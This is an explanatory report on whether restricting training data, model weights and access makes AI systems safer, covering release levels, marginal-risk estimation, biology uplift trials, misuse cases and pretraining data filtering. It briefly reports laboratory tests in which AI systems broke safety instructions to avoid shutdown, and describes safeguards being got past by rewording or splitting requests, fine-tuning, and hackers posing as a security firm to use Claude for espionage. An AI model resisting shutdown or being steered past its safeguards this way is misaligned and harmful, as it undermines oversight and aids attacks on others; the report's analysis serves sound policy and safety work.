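# Does restricting training data and access make AI systems safer?

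## What can be restricted, and what "safer" means

AI developers and governments try to reduce the risks of AI partly by restricting access to data, models and chips. A developer can remove documents about dangerous viruses from a model's training data, keep the finished model on its own servers, or sell access only to vetted customers. A government can block exports of the chips that foreign companies would need to build their own models. These measures apply at different stages of building and using a model, so choosing among them requires a basic understanding of those stages.

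### How developers make a language model

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, and now often computer code, images or actions on a computer too. It contains a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. During training, the network processes examples, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them when the output misses its target. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that the weights capture what the model has learned. Much of the argument about access is therefore about who holds them.

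The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by over 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages. Developers first collect examples from across the internet, delete duplicates, and often filter out some harmful or private material. The next stage is pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a network processes billions or trillions of examples. With text, it mostly learns to predict the next fragment of a sentence, and to do this well it has to pick up regularities in grammar, style and reasoning. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not adapted to any particular task.

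Post-training prepares the model for a particular use. It can include fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as medical images or good answers to users' questions. It can also include reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Developers also use post-training to make a model refuse dangerous requests. They then build the model into a product with a chat window, web search and filters, release it, and watch how people use it to find and fix problems.

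Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the same report's estimate, but the finished weights are files, and anyone who has them can copy the model or fine-tune it without paying for pretraining again. A developer with less money can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

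### Where a restriction can act

The earliest restriction a developer can apply is to filter the training data, removing chosen material before pretraining so that the model does not learn it. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the reason to act this early is that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove afterward. But much of the material worth removing is dual-use knowledge, which serves both legitimate work and serious harm. For example, the same textbook chapter may be useful to a virologist designing a vaccine and to someone planning an attack.

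Developers can also restrict access to the finished model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. People often call these models "open source", usually wrongly, because most releases leave out the training data and training code, so outsiders can adapt the model freely but cannot rebuild it from scratch.

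A developer who releases a model's weights mainly gives up control over safeguards, the measures meant to stop a system from helping with harm. Some safeguards are in the weights themselves, such as a trained habit of refusing certain requests. Others surround the model, including filters that screen questions and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns, and bans on abusive accounts. Someone who runs a downloaded model can leave out the surrounding measures, and Casper and colleagues add that enough fine-tuning will undo the trained ones in any model. Users still sometimes get harmful answers from closed models by rewording a request or breaking it into innocent-looking steps. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates the developer's ability to limit misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for a proprietary model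 and "almost none" for an open-weight model.

The last point at which access can be restricted is the means to build a model. The main inputs are computing power, data and engineering talent, and the United Nations panel adds that access to existing frontier models (the most capable ones of the day) matters more and more for producing the next ones. One company has 80% or more of the world market at each of several steps in the hardware supply chain: ASML makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC makes the most advanced chips, and Nvidia designs AI chips. Governments can use these chokepoints to restrict supply. Distillation blurs the line between this point and the previous one, because a developer who sells access to a model is in effect also selling material that competitors can use to build their own.

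### Degrees of release

There are several levels of access between a model that nobody outside the company has heard of and one that anybody can download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels, from fully closed to fully open, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a later version with seven. The table below follows the later version but merges its two most open levels.

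| Degree of release | What outsiders can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing directly | Everything |
| Hosted service | Use the model through an app or website | Screen requests, ban accounts, change or withdraw the model |
| Programming interface (API) | Send requests from their own software | The same, and cap the volume of requests |
| Fine-tuning through the service | Train the model further without holding its weights | The same, and monitor the fine-tuning |
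| Open weights | Download, run, alter and share the model | Set licence terms, publish a newer version |
| Open weights, code and data | All of that, and study or repeat the training | The same |

At each of these levels, the developer also chooses who gets access. A hosted service may be open to the public or only to approved users, and under staged access the developer admits more users over time. Solaiman notes that approval works less well for downloads, because the developer cannot see whether an approved researcher passes the files to a colleague. Licence terms are a weak substitute. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it.

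The step in the table that matters most is the one from a service to a download, because a developer can take it at any time but can never reverse it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. Later that year, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which came to draw over 3 million downloads a month from a single website. If someone had found a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version but could not have made anyone switch to it.

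Closed weights can also become public without the developer's consent. In 2022, the image model Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days into its developer's planned gradual release. Criminals or states might also steal the weights of the most valuable closed models, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of such theft up to December 2025.

### Safer against what?

A restriction can make an AI system safer in one respect but no safer, or less safe, in another. Three kinds of harm come up often, and a developer's limits on data or access affect each one differently.

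Most restrictions are meant to prevent deliberate misuse, in which a person sets out to do harm and the model supplies knowledge, labour or both. For example, it might find a flaw in a bank's software or explain a laboratory step that a novice would have got wrong. Some of this is already happening. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. For biological weapons, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice, but this does not show that anyone had received such help.

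A model can also behave badly when nobody intends harm. It may invent facts or write faulty code, or it may do something that looks more like disobedience. The United Nations panel describes laboratory tests in which AI systems violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Limits on access help only indirectly, chiefly because the developer of a closed model can patch or withdraw it. They also keep well-meaning users from accidentally weakening a model's trained safeguards, which can happen even when they fine-tune it on harmless data. But a model that misbehaves will still do so for approved customers and inside the company that built it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes models that might enable acute misuse if their weights are open from models that might pose major risks however the developer deploys them. Tse and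 colleagues leave loss of control (AI systems escaping human direction) out of their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does.

The third harm is concentration of power, which can occur even when the technology does exactly what its operators want. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, describes it as AI-driven concentration of power and resources in certain groups, especially those that own powerful systems or have access to them. In a mild case, a few firms set prices and terms for everybody else. In the extreme case, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a small group could use advanced AI to seize a state, and they count exclusive access to the relevant capabilities among the main risk factors. Their argument is a forecast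 about systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, but it does identify a risk that grows as access narrows.

Whether giving one company a decisive advantage counts as a safety harm depends partly on how "safety" is defined. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines a safe system as one unlikely to cause harm through misuse or malfunction. By that definition, a restriction that gave a company such an advantage could still be a pure gain in safety, though few people affected by it would see it that way. Decision-makers do better to name the harm a restriction should reduce, then assess its effects on other harms separately.

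Anthropic's handling of its model Mythos in April 2026 shows why. Mythos was exceptionally good at finding unknown flaws in software, a skill useful for both defense and attack. An advanced model of this kind found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be among the most secure in the world. The flaw let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets. Anthropic at first gave the model only to a fixed group of companies that run critical infrastructure, so that they could find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers had a comparable tool. This plausibly lowered the risk of misuse, but it also let one private company decide who could defend themselves with the best available tool and who had to wait. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), an opinion piece from the Stimson Center, a US foreign-policy think tank, objects to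 giving a company that power, but grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of its kind.

### The two basic arguments

The basic case for restriction is that a model cannot leak information it never learned or help people who cannot reach it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data without certain dual-use biology, and found that the gap in knowledge withstood far more hostile fine-tuning than safeguards added after training did. But the filtered models could use the missing information when the researchers put it into the prompt, so a model with a search tool may get back some of what the filter removed. Developers can also restrict access to the model itself. Under what the researcher Toby Shevlane called structured access, people can use a model only through an interface that the developer controls,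 which lets the developer enforce rules, watch for abuse and cut off abusers.

Opponents of restriction mostly accept this as a description of a single model, but their objections concern the world around it. People can get past a restriction by stealing weights, distilling a closed model or waiting for an open one. Restrictions can also weaken defenders, who benefit from models they can inspect, adapt and run on their own machines. The effort to keep attackers out may also divert money and attention from defenders, and the Stimson Center would rather see both go into repairing vulnerable software faster. Finally, restrictions concentrate control over a valuable technology in the hands of whoever administers them.

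Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much risk a restriction removes and for how long. A restriction can remove only a model's marginal risk, the part that people could not already bring about with other tools, and only until an unrestricted equivalent appears. Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones range from several months to about a year. A delay of that length could help a software company finish a patch it has already started, but it may change very little for a hospital with old software that nobody has budgeted to replace.

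## Estimating how much risk a restriction could remove

To estimate a model's marginal risk, an analyst has to work out what attackers can already do, what the model would add, and what they would use instead without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) sets out a method for this, based on threat modelling in computer security. The paper deals with open-weight models, but the same reasoning works for a data filter or an export ban, because in each case the analyst compares outcomes with and without the restriction.

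### The marginal-risk method

The method has six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are, what resources they have and how they would use the model. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws in software and writing malicious code call for separate analyses.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm people cause, or could cause, without the model.
3. List the existing defences, both technical (such as spam filters) and legal (such as laws against distributing child abuse images).
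4. Estimate the added risk in light of those risks and defences. A model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds little, and so does one that writes scam emails which filters already catch.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could deal with the added risk, for example by using the same model to find and repair flaws.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how fast models will improve and whether defenders will really invest in new tools.

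Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats and reached different conclusions. They judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws. Other tools for this had long existed, defenders could use the same models and had better access to their own systems, and the researchers knew of no case in which a malicious user had succeeded with an open model. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they found a considerable marginal risk. Anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, many such models ran on an ordinary phone, and there were already victims. Their conclusion about software flaws depended on the assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it is much harder to accept now that models like Mythos find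 flaws that human experts had missed for decades.

The researchers also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their steps and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. None of the six was enough on its own to show that open models had increased the risk to society, though this did not make the studies wrong. The gaps also helped explain why the debate had been so bad-tempered, since people who seemed to disagree about the danger had often analysed different steps.

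The estimate depends heavily on the baseline the analyst compares the model with. This can be the internet without any AI, a closed model with safeguards that sometimes fail, or the open-weight models people can already download. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. The company released Beam as an open-weight model in November 2026 and rated its effect on biological weapons risk as "Limited", which under the company's framework means that it does not materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the best of 13 open-weight models, but the next one scored 60.7%, so Beam adds almost nothing by that baseline. Compared with a world without such models, the same score looks alarming, because 31% was already enough to beat the median expert biologist.

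A baseline of existing open models suits a developer who wants to know what its own release will change. But this baseline becomes less informative over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If ten successive models each raise attackers' success rate by 5% over the previous one, every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, even though the success rate rises by 63% in total. A government deciding on a rule for all developers should therefore estimate the effect of the whole series.

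Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not weigh the risks of a release against its benefits, covers only threats that somebody has thought of, and does not get developers, websites and police to act together even when the analysis shows that they should.

### A worked example

A restriction on a model removes less risk when attackers can use substitutes. Suppose that attackers make 1,000 attempts a year at some kind of serious attack, and that 0.2% succeed with an unrestricted model (all the numbers here are invented). That is two successes a year. If attackers who cannot get this model turn to an older model, a search engine or a manual, and then succeed 0.15% of the time, there are still 1.5 successes a year, so the restriction prevents only 0.5.

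In general, the successes prevented per year equal the annual attempts multiplied by the difference between the two success rates. The table below holds attempts at 1,000 and varies only the alternatives available to attackers.

| What attackers can use instead | Success rate under the restriction | Successes per year | Averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal tools | 0.15% | 1.5 | 0.5 |
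| Much weaker tools | 0.05% | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Nothing that works | 0% | 0 | 2 |

If there is no substitute and attackers cannot succeed unaided, the restriction prevents both successes, four times as many as in the first case. An analyst who assessed the model's abilities perfectly could therefore still misjudge the value of restricting it by a factor of four.

The result also depends on whether the restriction changes the number of attempts and on how long it lasts. If it leads 200 of the 1,000 attackers to give up, the remaining 800 succeed 1.2 times a year at the 0.15% rate, and the restriction averts 0.8 successful attacks a year instead of 0.5. If someone publishes an equally capable open model after six months, a restriction that averts 0.5 successful attacks a year averts only 0.25 in total. The decision-maker has to weigh this benefit against the restriction's drawbacks, including any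 attacks that succeed because defenders could not get the model either.

### How the US government used the method

The most prominent official use of marginal risk so far is *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, wrote the report because an executive order by President Biden required it. The report separated the risks of publishing weights from the risks of AI in general, and did the same for benefits. On that basis, NTIA concluded that the government should not restrict open weights at the time and recommended monitoring instead.

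The government was to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if necessary. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, the Benton Institute's summary of the report, lists measuring the lag between when a capability appears in leading closed models and when it appears in open ones as one of the evaluation tasks. That lag limits how long a restriction on weights can help. The possible actions included restrictions on access to models, so the agency had postponed deciding whether to impose them.

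Since then, open-weight models have improved quickly, and all 13 that Reflection AI tested in 2026 scored above the 31% expert reference on the pathogen test. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but in August 2026 Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that his administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. That week, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with hacking scores close to those of leading American systems. The NTIA's reasoning still holds up, but its evidence is more than two years old.

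### What trials in biology have measured

Researchers have tried hardest to measure the added risk directly in biology. In an uplift trial, they give one group a model and the internet, give another group only the internet, and compare how well the groups do on the same tasks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) collects the trials since 2023 (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons). The earlier trials were small, and most found no clear effect.

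| Trial | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | 15 teams | Plan a biological attack | No significant difference |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 biologists with PhDs, 50 students | Answer questions about making a biological threat | Slightly better answers with GPT-4, not significant |
| Anthropic, 2024 | 30 experts | Mixed CBRN questions | No significant difference |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 8 people | Laboratory work | No evidence of uplift |
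| Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025 | 10 novices | Make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin | AI group did somewhat better, but the trial was too small to tell |

In 2024, many people cited the RAND and OpenAI trials as evidence that language models added nothing to a search engine. The trials are now mainly of historical interest because both tested models far behind today's, and the models the RAND teams used often refused to help. Still, the experts in OpenAI's trial improved by 0.88 points out of 10 for accuracy, compared with 0.25 for the students, an early hint that people with training may gain more than novices. Anthropic's 2025 trial was the first to find a large effect. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a weapon, and those using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those without it. This result was one reason Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards.

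Two much better trials appeared in February 2026, and their results seem to conflict. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) studied written and computer work. Ten people without a scientific background answered difficult biology questions, sometimes with models and sometimes without, and 47 people with scientific and programming experience did longer coding tasks either with or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with model access could consult several leading models. Access to the models raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%.

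Novices with models were about 3.5 times as accurate as novices without them, which is a very large effect. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 times, which the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) repeats, is an odds ratio. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices with models scored 28%, novices without them 5%, and experts with only the internet 22%. Safeguards did not get in the way much, since 90% of the participants with models gave no sign of having had trouble with the safeguards.

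*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience, worked on five harmless tasks that together resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how. They randomly chose 77 participants and gave them access to the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group they came from.

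The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four did so in the group with models (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%). The other results were more favourable to the models. In growing human cells, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and they did so about six days sooner. The model group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (some harm) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

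That range is wide because so few people completed the core tasks. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group to do so. At the actual rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success. Its results make very large effects unlikely for novices using 2025 models, but they cannot distinguish between no effect and one that would matter a good deal. A trial of this size would probably miss an effect like the one in the invented example above, where the restriction reduced attackers' success by a factor of 1.33.

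Most of this evidence is about novices, although trained people are closer to being able to build a weapon. In Anthropic's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhDs wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. They averaged 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with only the internet, though graders did not consider even the best plans fully workable. No public trial seems to have measured how much a model helps experts in the laboratory, which is arguably the most important gap in this literature.

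Nearly all of these trials also compare a model with the internet, whereas someone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to compare it with the next-best model. Reflection AI ran a small trial closer to this, comparing novices using Beam with novices using Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The difference was not statistically significant, but a trial that small could easily miss a real difference.

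### Why test scores and laboratory results diverge

The laboratory trial's main result surprised many experts because models had already beaten most virologists on written troubleshooting questions. One explanation is that people who write test questions know the right terms and include the relevant details. A novice with a dish of dying cells may not know which details matter, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone often did better than novices using the same kind of model. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49% and the assisted novices 25%. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the participants with models never uploaded a picture of what they were looking at, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

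A test score is an average over separate questions, but a laboratory project fails if any one of its stages fails. If each of three stages works 40% of the time, independently of the others, only 6.4% of people will complete all three. Raising each stage's success rate to 50% would almost double this to 12.5%, but the difference would be hard to detect with 77 people in a group.

The most common explanation has been tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn only by doing the work. If this is the main barrier, better models may not lower it much. But Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reexamined the participants' chat logs and notebooks from the 2025 trial and found a different barrier, which better models might lower. In the task that required assembling pieces of DNA, participants first had to choose the right pieces, which is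 done on a computer and needs no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having chosen correctly, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from a model.

By the new count, only 29 people started the laboratory work with materials and a method that could have succeeded, and 12 of them (41%) completed the hands-on part successfully. The original count implied a success rate of 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Some of the failure in 2025 was therefore due to the models, and this part of the barrier is already disappearing. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to biological harm needs only basic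 laboratory skills. Both articles come from SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent biological threats, and neither replaces a new trial with current models, but the notebook evidence is hard to dismiss.

Written tests remain useful as a quick first check, because a model that does badly on them probably cannot help a novice much. A high score used to be a warning sign, but now that every serious model gets one, it does little to distinguish the more dangerous models. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many test tasks no longer provide useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that may matter more for real risks.

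### Recorded misuse

Another approach is to look at what attackers have done with models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its closed model, Claude, to spy on about 30 companies and government agencies. The hackers broke the work into innocent-looking pieces and told Claude it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses and stealing passwords. The hackers got into a small number of the targets. Some of Claude's output was made up, including passwords that did not work. Anthropic noticed the activity, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

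Gounder (2026) recounts in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. The company blocked them, but the phrase "could have supported" describes the research, not the scientists' intentions.

The best-known recent case on the open side took place in Taiwan. ChinaTechNews.com's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan* (2026) reports that over four days in July 2026, hackers used AI agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out a series of actions) to map 21 government systems, break into 85 accounts and take 2,500 personnel records. The figures come from Dream, the Israeli AI firm that discovered the attack. Taiwan's digital ministry confirmed an attack from overseas but described a mixture of conventional hacking and AI agents, whereas some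 accounts called the operation "fully autonomous". The ministry also said the agencies had "handled" the incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026).

The hackers' use of open-source tools in this case does not show that restricting model weights would have stopped them. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous 'end-to-end' AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* called the attack "fully open source", but the ministry's example of the tools was OpenClaw, which is open-source agent software. Such software can run on a closed model as well as an open one, so its use does not show that the hackers had downloaded a model's weights.

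Counts of cases like these cannot show whether open or closed models cause more harm. A company that runs a closed model can search its records for abuse, and Anthropic publishes what it finds. Nobody keeps such records for a model on a criminal's own computer. Investigators may find the stolen files and the malicious code, but they usually cannot tell which model, if any, the criminal used. Recorded cases therefore overstate the harm from closed models relative to open ones, especially for the companies that search hardest. Abusive images are a partial exception, because the output circulates and investigators can sometimes trace it to a family of models.

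A case report also leaves out what the attackers would have done otherwise. A state-backed group has skilled staff and could probably have switched to another model, which would put it in the first row of the table above. An absence of cases doesn't prove much either. In the invented example, if successes occur independently, there would be no successful attack in about 14% of years with the unrestricted model and about 22% of years with the restriction. That difference is small enough that it would take decades of counting successful attacks to show that the restriction worked.

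### How much evidence a restriction needs

Since the evidence is this weak, the decision often depends on who has the burden of proof. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, puts it on those who want restrictions. It argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. Such measures include DNA suppliers screening their orders and software firms repairing their products. It warns that under a looser standard, a vague fear would be enough to leave everyone renting their most important tools from a few companies. The commentary still accepts some duties before release, including outside tests and a documented decision.

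This is a serious argument, and the drawback it describes is real even if the feared attack never comes. But its August 2025 claim that the best models offered bad actors only negligible advantages is now out of date. The espionage case became public less than three months later, and the trial by Zhang and colleagues soon after.

The case for acting early is mainly about what happens if the first decision is wrong. Among people who have run such trials, one of the researchers behind the laboratory trial comes closest to making this case, in a post from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. The post recommends large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each new model in between. This plan accepts a few months of extra risk between trials, so the post notes that it does not work for releases that a developer cannot undo. The post also urges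 companies to build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because good ones take months to develop.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which is not much for this industry, but it took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. A rule that required a trial result before any restriction would in practice always rely on evidence about last year's models. A rule that required developers to prove that a model gives novices no meaningful help would be no easier to satisfy, because the same trial's range extends to an increase of 2.6 times. With evidence this imprecise, whichever side has the burden of proof will usually lose, so assigning the burden nearly decides whether a model is restricted.

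A sensible way to set it is to ask how far the model is ahead of the available alternatives. Suppose again that a model adds 0.5 successful attacks a year. If the model is closed and the developer finds and fixes the problem after a year, the mistake leads to 0.5 attacks. If the weights are public and defences take four years to catch up, it leads to 2. But if someone else would have released an equally capable model six months later anyway, only 0.25 of those attacks are due to the early release. The case for caution is therefore strongest when a model is well ahead of every other open model, and weak when it only matches them. OpenAI reasoned partly along these lines when it released gpt-oss in 2025, two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5.

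Decision-makers can also agree in advance on what would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters would associate a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. Although that figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, a government could use one like it to set a threshold before the results come in, when nobody yet knows whose interests the threshold will harm. If a closed model crossed it, safeguards could be tightened within weeks. With open weights, a restriction could affect only the next release, so the threshold would have to be low enough to leave a margin for the models people have already downloaded.

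## Filtering dangerous documents out of the training data

Many developers say they filter their training data, but in 2025 O'Brien and colleagues noted that these companies had not said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the effect. The best public evidence therefore comes from a handful of experiments, the most thorough of which is O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*.

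### The procedure

The developer first defines what the model should not learn. A broad definition, such as all of virology, is easy to apply and leaves few gaps, but it also removes knowledge that doctors and vaccine researchers need. A narrow definition keeps more of that knowledge, but somebody has to decide which dual-use knowledge to remove. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering protects more durably when it removes a whole area of science or engineering than when it removes a niche topic. It is less clear whether this works for hacking, which Moonshot targeted in its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, because attack and defence overlap so much.

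*Position* (2026) accuses alignment researchers of unintentionally building a censor's toolkit. It objects that a government could use the same filtering procedure to keep a historical event out of a model. This is a good reason for developers to publish their definitions of dangerous content, even if they keep the documents private.

Next, the developer needs labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that sorts documents into categories. Expert labels are the most reliable, but they are expensive and tend to cover one kind of text. O'Brien and colleagues started with 24,453 scientific papers that the makers of a biology quiz had marked as relevant to biological threats, and 66,360 papers on general biology. Because a classifier trained only on papers might miss the same facts in a lecture or a news story, the researchers had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, exams and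 articles, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web documents.

For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic had no labelled documents, so they had Claude write some by answering both dangerous questions and ordinary science questions. This is cheap, but documents written by a model may not resemble those on the web.

The third step is a simple screen, because running a large model over hundreds of millions of documents would take too much compute. O'Brien and colleagues used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, including "filoviruses" but also "bioinformatics". Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data. On test documents, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant ones, but only 44% to 58% of what it flagged was relevant. That is a sensible balance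 for a first screen, because no later step checks the documents it misses.

The developer can then delete everything the blocklist flagged, or pass those documents to a stronger classifier and keep the ones it judges harmless. Using the classifier saves useful text, but it is more complicated and lets more dangerous documents through, because the classifier makes mistakes. O'Brien and colleagues trained ModernBERT-Large, a small language model, as this classifier. It read each document in chunks and flagged the whole document if any chunk looked suspicious.

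A more capable classifier does not always lead to a safer model. Chen and colleagues compared several methods on their synthetic documents using the F1 score, which combines the share of harmful documents found with the share of flagged documents that are harmful (1 is perfect). Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller, specially trained model scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they tried adding it as a second step after the small model. A model trained on the resulting data was slightly better at answering dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect the filter failed because real web documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. Developers should therefore judge a filter by testing a model trained on the filtered data, and treat the classifier's test score as a rough guide.

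The classifier scores each document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. O'Brien and colleagues chose a very low threshold, 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, which removed about 5% of the documents in the last phase of training. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed about 2%. They came to think that removing too little is a more common problem than removing too much, because deleting almost a tenth of the data had done little harm on most tests. Chen and colleagues settled on 0.939, at which no score on a test of useful abilities dropped significantly. The two teams used different classifiers, so comparing their thresholds does not show which team filtered more.

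Finally, the developer trains one model on the filtered data and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data. Without the second model for comparison, a low score on dangerous questions might only mean that the first is weak in general. Both models should train on the same amount of text. To make up for the removed documents, Chen and colleagues drew on a larger pool, and O'Brien and colleagues reused a little of the remaining data.

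Training a twin doubles the cost, so a developer would probably make this comparison with small models before applying the filter to a large one. Checking early also matters because, as Casper and colleagues warn, developers may not discover a faulty filter until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

### How small error rates add up

Suppose a dataset contains 400 million documents, about as many as O'Brien and colleagues used for pretraining, and 0.1% of them, or 400,000, are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful documents leaves 20,000 in the data. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents, the developer discards about 4 million of those, and more than nine out of ten discarded documents are harmless.

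Changing the threshold trades one error for the other. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is typical.

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Harmful documents left | Harmless documents discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 0.1% | 80,000 | 0.4 million |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 20,000 | 4 million |
| Low | 99% | 5% | 4,000 | 20 million |

Lowering the threshold from medium to low removes another 16,000 harmful documents and another 16 million harmless ones, or about a thousand harmless documents for each harmful one. This can still be worthwhile for a developer with more web text than it can use. But the false positives are concentrated around the filtered subject. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* discarded a news story about oil prices that mentioned the Omicron variant and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short. Losing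 those matters little, but the filter also discarded papers on Crohn's disease and hepatitis B, whose loss could well matter to a medical researcher.

A classifier's test results can hide this problem if harmful documents are much more common in the test than on the web. Suppose half of the test documents are harmful and the classifier has 96% precision and 96% recall. It then wrongly flags 4% of harmless documents. In the dataset above, it would discard 16 million harmless documents to remove 384,000 harmful ones.

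Using two screens in a row discards fewer harmless documents but lets more harmful ones through. The second classifier checks only the documents that the blocklist flagged, so it can restore harmless ones but can't catch harmful ones that the blocklist missed. If the blocklist catches 98% of harmful documents and the second classifier confirms 95% of those, the combined recall is 93%, and about 28,000 harmful documents stay in the data.

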